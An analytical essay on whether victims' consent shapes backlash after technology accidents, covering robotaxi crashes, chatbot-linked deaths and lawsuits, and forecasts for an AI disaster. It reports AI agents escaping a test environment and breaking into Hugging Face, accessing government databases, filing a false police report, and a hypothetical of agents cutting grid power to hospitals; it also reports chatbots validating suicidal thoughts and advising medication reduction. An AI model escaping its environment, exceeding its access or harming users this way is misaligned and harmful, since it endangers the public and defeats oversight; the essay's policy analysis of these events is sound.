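Survey respondents closely associate imposed risks with dread, so a pedestrian's death might turn people against self-driving cars for a long time. Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues (2022) could examine this in *Automated Vehicle Failure* because they had started an online survey of American adults about two weeks before the crash. The survey closed on 30 April, after 1,409 people had answered.

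People's general impression of automated vehicles, trust in them, acceptance of them and sense of their safety all fell significantly after the crash. The first three had recovered about a month later, but perceived safety had not recovered when the survey ended, six weeks after Herzberg died.

A statistically significant fall can still be small. Polls by the American Automobile Association give a better idea of the size. In April 2018, 73% of American drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63% in late 2017. But the figure had been 78% at the start of 2017, before a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian, so even after the ten-point rise it was below its earlier level.

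It is also uncertain how much of the change was due to Herzberg's death. Five days later, Walter Huang died when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a highway barrier in California. The survey and the poll both covered a period in which a bystander and a user had died, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two deaths.

Experiments could separate them, but researchers have paid more attention to who was driving. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (2020), 396 people read about crashes between a vehicle and a pedestrian and divided the blame among the vehicle's user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, its manufacturer and the government. When the vehicle was fully autonomous, they put little blame on the user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. They also blamed the government more when the crash was severe.

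This suggests that Tesla's defense of blaming the driver may not work for robotaxis. A passenger in the back seat has no more control over the car than a pedestrian does. If a robotaxi kills a passenger, the company may face much the same anger and lawsuits as if it had killed a pedestrian, even though the passenger chose to get in.

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan varied who dies in a series of surveys published in 2016. In one, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral for an automated car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents were less keen to buy such a car for themselves. Their moral judgment is weak evidence about consent, because sacrificing one person to save ten is attractive whoever they are. They were also judging how engineers should program a car, not whether a company should survive an accident.

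### Video, money and permits

Cruise's treatment after the October accident probably had as much to do with its honesty as with who the victim was. The DMV said Cruise had failed to disclose the full details of the collision, according to KQED. The DMV said it had not at first seen video of the car dragging the victim, while Cruise said it had shared the video. The legal grounds for the suspension included misrepresenting safety information and the finding that the vehicles were unsafe. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false accident report that omitted the dragging, and it paid $500,000.

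Cruise had opponents before the accident, too. San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) welcomed the suspension and repeated the city's earlier request that safety requirements be set before robotaxis expanded there.

Uber and General Motors were also losing large amounts of money on self-driving cars, with little prospect of profit soon. Argo AI, a developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in October 2022 without having had an accident like Uber's or Cruise's. Ford's reason was that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles were still a long way off. If a well-funded project can close for that reason alone, the accidents at Uber and Cruise may only have sped up closures that would have happened anyway.

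Tesla was in a stronger position because it earned money from selling cars, whether or not its driver assistance ever became fully autonomous.

The law also gave regulators less power over Tesla than over Cruise. Cruise needed a state permit to run cars without drivers, so the DMV could stop it in a day. A private owner needs no such permit to use Autopilot. To force a change, NHTSA normally has to investigate, find a defect and seek a recall, and a software recall may require only an update. In December 2023, after a long investigation prompted by crashes into parked emergency vehicles, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added more warnings for inattentive drivers, and no one had to stop driving.

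That difference in regulatory power explains much of why Cruise's cars came off the road after a pedestrian was injured, while Tesla's stayed on the road after Benavides was killed. Consent cannot explain the different outcomes, because neither victim had accepted the risk.

### One company's exit

The field survived both Uber's accident and Cruise's. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a commercial robotaxi service around Phoenix in December 2018, less than nine months after Herzberg died in the same metropolitan area. In March 2024, while Cruise was still off the road, California allowed Waymo to expand in Los Angeles and south of San Francisco. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week by 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

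Cruise's exit may have helped Waymo by removing its main competitor in San Francisco. Regulators could punish one company without giving up the technology, because another was ready to provide it. The air force in the earlier example did not have this option, because no other air force could take over its training.

In June 2026 a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. She had even less chance to avoid the car than a pedestrian does. NHTSA opened a special investigation, one of nearly 50 since 2016 into Tesla crashes reportedly involving driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

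In October a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man who had walked onto a freeway in Vallejo, California. The driver said the car was using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver assistance system. A preliminary police review found that the car had braked and swerved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026).

In March 2026 the federal regulator NHTSA widened its investigation of how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility to about 3.2 million cars, a step it has to take before demanding a recall, according to IT之家 (2026), in *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解*. The crashes that led to the investigation include the first known pedestrian death linked to the system, in Arizona in 2023. The victim, Johna Story, had got out of her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident. Tesla settled with her family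 in 2026.

Meanwhile, Tesla has put driverless cars on the road. NHTSA (2026) estimated the fleet at about 1,000 robotaxis when it began reviewing a complaint in October that they speed in school zones. The agency listed no crashes or injuries.

### Restrictions without a victim

Waymo's record in 2026 fits the consent explanation badly. In January one of its robotaxis hit a child who had run into the street near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo kept operating. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that in August a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and that he died. The accident began much like Cruise's and had a worse outcome, but Waymo still operates in Dallas and has since opened its service there to teenagers.

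California's toughest action against Waymo followed incidents in which nobody was hurt. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past police cars holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

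Continuing exposure explains this DMV order better than consent does. No one had died, but construction workers would have been in danger again the next day. Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May after similar incidents, recalled its fleet to change the software, and returned to freeways in July, but the problem came back.

Waymo also took its cars off freeways in other states, which the order did not require. It could still use ordinary streets, including those of Los Angeles, where it has more than 1,000 robotaxis. The DMV could respond this narrowly because rules it adopted in April let it restrict part of a company's operations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). That option may make regulators less likely to shut down an entire service after the next serious injury, whoever the victim is.

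Waymo, meanwhile, operated in 15 cities in November 2026. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that the company wants to expand its fleet fivefold from about 4,000 cars. The safety figures help its case for expansion. In Los Angeles County, its crashes tripled in 2025 as it added cars, but fewer than 1% of those in 2026 caused a suspected serious injury, and the company reports fewer crashes per mile each year, according to *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

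More driving will still expose more outsiders to harm. The campaigner Luiza Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, points out that Waymo drove nearly half of its 121 million miles in California over 18 months without a passenger. An accident during those miles could have harmed only people who had not chosen to ride. Officials in San Diego want more control over where robotaxis operate. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, who used to champion Waymo, now tells the industry to "prove it before you deploy it". He worries that stalled cars could block ambulances and fire engines in an emergency, endangering people who may never have ridden in a robotaxi.

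## What would civilian victims change after an AI disaster?

AI developers have no equivalent of a crew. A new submarine or fighter first endangers the people aboard, and their deaths can expose a fault before it harms anyone else, as the loss of Thresher did. The engineers who train a language model work in offices, so if the model fails badly, the victims will mostly be users, such as someone who follows its medical advice, or bystanders, such as a patient in a hospital that loses power.

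Some victims could be volunteer professionals, such as a soldier who dies because an AI system misread his unit's position. But new models don't go through a stage in which only such people are in danger, the way new aircraft do with their test pilots.

Some victims would be hard to classify. A bank's customers chose the bank but not its AI software, so they would be bystanders if the software failed. Children who talk to chatbots are users, but their consent is doubtful. OpenAI intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over and requires a parent's permission for anyone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), but a parent who agrees to homework help has not really accepted a risk of suicide on the child's behalf.

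### Deaths linked to chatbots

People have blamed ChatGPT for the deaths of both users and bystanders. In 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They said the chatbot had validated his self-destructive thoughts, and OpenAI replied that his "misuse" of it had caused or contributed to any harm. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes this case, as well as others in which the victim was not the user. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut, after conversations with the chatbot that lawyers say worsened his mental illness. The widow of a man killed in a mass shooting at Florida State University is suing because the accused gunman had consulted ChatGPT. In February 2026 a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed eight people after months of conversations with it, according to RadarOnline's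 *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026).

These cases allow a rough comparison within one program, and so far the response to both kinds of death has been much the same. Relatives sued, and OpenAI added safeguards and kept ChatGPT on the market. The clearest new rules followed the deaths of users, which is the opposite of what the consent explanation predicts. In October 2025, after several teenagers had died by suicide, California passed a law requiring companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. A similar law took effect in New York that November. The comparison is weak, though, because teenagers cannot consent as a test pilot can, and in the shootings most of the blame naturally fell on the shooter.

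On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. Their attorneys general complained of suicides, dangerous medical advice and help with planning mass shootings, without separating harm to users from harm to bystanders. A much larger group of 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta, the owner of Facebook, in 2023 (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations against OpenAI.

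The states want civil penalties and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). That demand has little to do with teenagers and chatbots, so deaths in one activity can evidently give officials an opening to restrict another.

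Bereaved families have asked for less. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died by suicide in April 2026, want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his father called AI "beneficial to humanity" and asked why it had to engage with children. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, announced two other suits against OpenAI at the same time.

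If earlier litigation is a guide, such suits will end in restrictions. In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle claims over harm to children for $18 billion and to adopt stronger safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The measures bound only Meta, but Levy writes that the company quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI now says it wants rules that cover the whole industry. A company facing restrictions has an interest in its rivals facing them too.

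### Break-ins without casualties

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September. In other cases, agents accessed government databases without permission and submitted a false police report. No one is known to have died in any of these incidents.

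OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. OpenAI said it had stopped training its most capable models and would not resume until they had additional safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. After its models broke into three organizations during misconfigured tests, Anthropic halted external tests of their hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

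As at Palomares and Thule, danger to outsiders prompted a response even though no outsider was known to have died. But these pauses were voluntary, and the companies could end them when they chose. OpenAI also had a legal reason to publicize its pause. In September, Florida had asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and OpenAI mentioned the pause in its reply to reporters. Florida's motion was still pending in November.

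### Opinion before an accident

The break-ins seem to have changed public opinion only slightly. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's had about as many, chance alone could explain the three-point difference. The August figure may also have already reflected the July attack.

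Even so, support for slower development is broad. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in a survey by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI, not stop it.

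Majorities like these have had little effect so far. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a 2023 poll in which about 60% supported a six-month pause in AI development, but developers did not pause.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports the best experiment on AI regulation, though it did not cover accidents. In December 2025, the researchers had 14,239 people in seven countries choose between pairs of invented regulations. People chose regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference was weaker in India, and in China it was not statistically significant. The researchers note that views on regulating nuclear energy have been very sensitive to prominent events, and they expect views on AI to change with experience too. But nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies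 whether an AI accident kills users or bystanders, so any estimate of how much the victims' consent matters has to come from studies of soldiers and cars.

### Preparing for a backlash

Some AI executives expect a disaster to change the politics of AI quickly. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026) reprints an Axios report of 9 October that leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through scenarios for a political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, power or water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. According to Anadolu Agency's *AI firms prepare for backlash over potential catastrophic event*, they fear strict regulation or even a halt to developing advanced systems. OpenAI said that it rehearses many scenarios and does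 not regard them as inevitable.

These expectations are weak evidence of what would happen, because the insiders are unnamed and their companies hope to shape the laws that politicians would propose afterward. The obstacles to a crackdown that they list are more informative: Congress knows little about the technology, the economy now depends heavily on investment in AI, and anyone can already download capable models that no company can recall.

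### A request for a freeze

On 12 November 2026, nine days after the Democrats won back control of Congress, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new models. The groups are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, as Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* explains. Their argument has several steps:

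1. The law lets a court stop unlawful business practices, and these include creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's use of their property.
2. The companies' systems have already broken into other people's computers.
3. The companies' own leaders have warned that worse could follow, and they have no reliable way to control what they are building.
4. The court should therefore act before a catastrophe and not after it.

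CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* also claims that the danger will grow as companies hand more of their research to AI. According to Common Dreams, the plaintiffs also cite David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official who thinks the risks are much larger than those of a single nuclear plant meltdown.

None of the plaintiffs in the advocacy groups' suit to freeze new AI models is a victim in the ordinary sense. The groups say they were harmed because they had to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. If AI caused a deadly blackout, the families of those who died would have much clearer losses, so a similar suit would start from a stronger position.

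Earlier lawsuits suggest how the companies might respond. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* describes a proposed class action in 2023 that asked for a temporary freeze on OpenAI's products and their development. OpenAI kept releasing models. In 2025 a resident of Hawaii asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could show that it was safe. According to his article in todayheadline, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. Civilian deaths would not remove that objection, but they might make a judge less comfortable accepting it.

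### What carries over from earlier accidents

Lack of consent applies most directly to AI, and people are already arguing about it. In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* reports that he excluded catastrophic risks such as a serious loss of control. Illinois governor JB Pritzker replied that Altman should not be deciding for humanity which bad things to accept. Cybernews' *Sam Altman's AI harms remark draws fierce backlash* quotes the technology company Proton as saying that Altman was happy to accept them "as long as they happen to you". Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) collects angrier replies.

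Starr used past deaths to infer what the public had accepted, whereas Altman was asking for acceptance in advance. After a disaster, opponents would quote him, and it would be hard to claim that the dead had agreed. But most of his critics already wanted stricter rules, so their anger is weak evidence of how everyone else would react.

Victims of an AI disaster could also sue, because AI developers are private companies, which the Feres doctrine does not protect. Bystanders would usually have a stronger claim than users, since a careless user can lose some or all of an award. But lawsuits might not put a large developer out of business. If courts awarded $18 million for each of 1,000 deaths, the total would be $18 billion, the same as Meta's settlement, and Meta is still in business. Anthropic's planned stock market listing could value it at about $1.4 trillion. A small developer could go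 bankrupt over a single accident.

The public's continuing exposure to a hazard explained many of the earlier restrictions better than whether the victims had consented to the risk. After an AI accident, that exposure would be unusually widespread, because the same model would still be running in millions of homes and offices the next day. It would also be unusually easy to reduce if the model ran on the developer's own computers, because the developer could switch off one version or block one function within hours. Demand for broader limits might then fade, much as protest did once nuclear tests moved underground.

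Substitutes make it easier to punish one company than to stop all of them. If a court shut down ChatGPT, its customers could move to Google or Anthropic within a day. Nothing could replace the whole field, but older models could do much of the work of newer ones. This helps the plaintiffs in San Francisco, because even a complete victory would leave today's chatbots running, as Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* points out. Grounding the shuttle, by contrast, left NASA with no way to launch a crew. However, a freeze on new models would do nothing about the dangers of models already in use.

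Strategic rivalry is the main force in the opposite direction. In September, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump said two days later that whoever wins with AI wins. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) argues that Trump regards AI as a contest with China and that significant safety legislation looked unlikely before a major incident.

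Trump has since softened a little. In November he told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails but would not accept "a deep second position" behind China, as The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that he would not allow anything that would "stifle" the technology, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. These statements are compatible with limits on particular models or uses, but not with a halt.

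*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues the opposite, that self-interest could lead rival governments to a moratorium, even without trust between them, as they come to believe that uncontrolled AI would harm them too. Some kinds of disaster could speed this up. If a developer lost control of its own system, the Chinese and US governments might both conclude that it could happen to them. But if one country's hackers attacked the other, the country attacked would have a reason to build AI faster.

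### Who gets the blame?

At Cavalese nobody disputed that the jet had cut the cable. The cause of a chatbot death is easier to dispute, because the users often had other troubles and a person always acted between the chatbot's reply and the death. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her in 2025 but dropped the case for lack of evidence.

Even a large number of deaths caused by a widely used product could be hard to detect. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and their suicide rate is roughly the worldwide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year. About 45,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the rate by 1%, it would cause another 450 deaths a year, more than three times as many as died on Thresher. Suicide rates often change by more than 1% from one year to the next, so nobody would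 notice the increase in the totals.

Unlike fallout, chatbots leave written records. The Raines could show a court what their son had read. Such records make individual cases more vivid, but they don't show how many cases there are or prove that the person would have lived without the chatbot.

A malicious user gives the developer someone else to blame. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, citing Axios, reports that a hacker from China recently stole the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, allegedly with the help of several AI tools, including models developed in China. He also asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help him find places to sell the data. If patients had died because of such an attack, the public would have been angry first with the hacker and then with the companies in two countries whose tools had each contributed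 to it.

Openly released models weaken the response further. Once people have copied a model onto their own computers, its developer cannot switch it off, so the public would remain exposed even after a pause or the company's closure. An attack with such a model could also increase demand for AI. Axios reports that most cybersecurity professionals think only AI can stop rogue AI.

### How far could the response go?

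The best argument for expecting a harsh response is that an AI disaster with civilian victims might have none of the features that combined to protect earlier programs. In those programs, the dead had volunteered, their families often could not sue, the armed forces controlled much of the information, and most of the public was in no danger. Air forces could also move the danger away from people by flying higher over towns, which would be harder with AI because banks, hospitals and families all use the same few models. Most Americans already want slower development, and two leading developers paused some of their work before anyone had died. If all this is right, the survival of crewed programs is a poor guide to AI, and a company that relies on it will underestimate the public's anger.

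The opposing argument is that strategic value limited the response even when the dead were outsiders. The Marines flew the Prowler for 21 years after Cavalese, and the superpowers kept testing bombs underground. AI matters at least as much to the American government now, and an enormous number of users would miss it. A government can also easily restrict only part of it, by banning one model, one use or one kind of release, and truthfully say that it has acted. Even if the new Congress wanted broader restrictions, Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of both houses.

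The second argument fits the record better. Harm to outsiders has often led to restrictions, but no government in these cases gave up a technology it considered vital. The record is less informative about a danger that reaches a whole population and that the developers themselves fear. Fallout is the closest precedent, and the rivals eventually stopped the activity that caused it.

### Four possible disasters

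The judgments in this table are rough and apply to a disaster in the United States within the next two years. A halt across the field means that all the leading developers stop work on new models for at least several months.

| Disaster | Pause by one developer | Lasting restriction | One company's exit | Halt across the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's agents cut power to hospitals | Very likely | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
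| A criminal does the same with an openly released model | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Terrorists make a pathogen with AI help | Likely | Very likely | Possible | Possible |
| A product contributes to many scattered deaths | Unlikely | Very likely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |

Suppose agents escape from a test and disable part of the power grid in winter. Hospital generators run out of fuel after a few days, and 200 patients die. The most likely response is a pause by the responsible developer, since OpenAI paused its training when nobody had died. A restriction on the dangerous practice would probably follow, such as a ban on running these tests on computers with any route to the internet.

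The developer's survival would depend heavily on its honesty, as Cruise's did. The pause might spread to the other developers if investigators could not find the cause, or found the same fault in everyone's models. The Navy's review after Thresher was so broad partly because the cause was uncertain. The response would be milder if investigators blamed the electricity company's poor security or the hospitals' fuel supplies.

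If a criminal caused the same blackout with an openly released model, no developer could end the danger by pausing. The government would more likely restrict the release of future models and spend more on defensive AI. That could change if the model's developer had ignored specific warnings before publishing it.

A pathogen would be the hardest test of these judgments. Suppose a small group releases an engineered virus that kills 5,000 people, and the police find that an AI model helped the group through several difficult steps. All the victims would be bystanders, everyone else would still be in danger, and few things frighten people more than an epidemic. The most likely outcome is still lasting restrictions on what models may tell people about biology, on who may use the most capable models, and on laboratories that sell DNA.

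A halt across the field is more plausible here than after a blackout. Several companies' models could probably have given the same help, so punishing one company would leave the public exposed. A virus would also threaten China as much as the United States, which might make an agreement between them possible. The chance of a halt would depend heavily on what the AI had contributed. If the group included trained virologists, developers would argue that it could have managed without AI, and the dispute might last for years. That defense would fail if the group were amateurs. In either case, if AI were needed to help design the vaccine, that would be a reason not to halt.

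If an AI product caused scattered deaths, they would look like the chatbot cases, but with more victims. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, gave her a schedule for reducing her medication. OpenAI answered that the case involved an older version, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after she died, eight months before her parents sued. When models last only a year or two, a company may withdraw one before a regulator tries to stop it.

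Even 2,000 such deaths would therefore be more likely to lead to a restriction than a pause. Laws and settlements might, for example, forbid chatbots to give advice on doses or require them to refer users who ask about doses to a doctor. A small company that sold nothing else might close. Evidence that a large company had estimated the deaths in advance and concealed the estimate would probably damage it more than another thousand deaths would. It would weaken the company's argument about causation and show that users had never known the risk they were supposed to have accepted.
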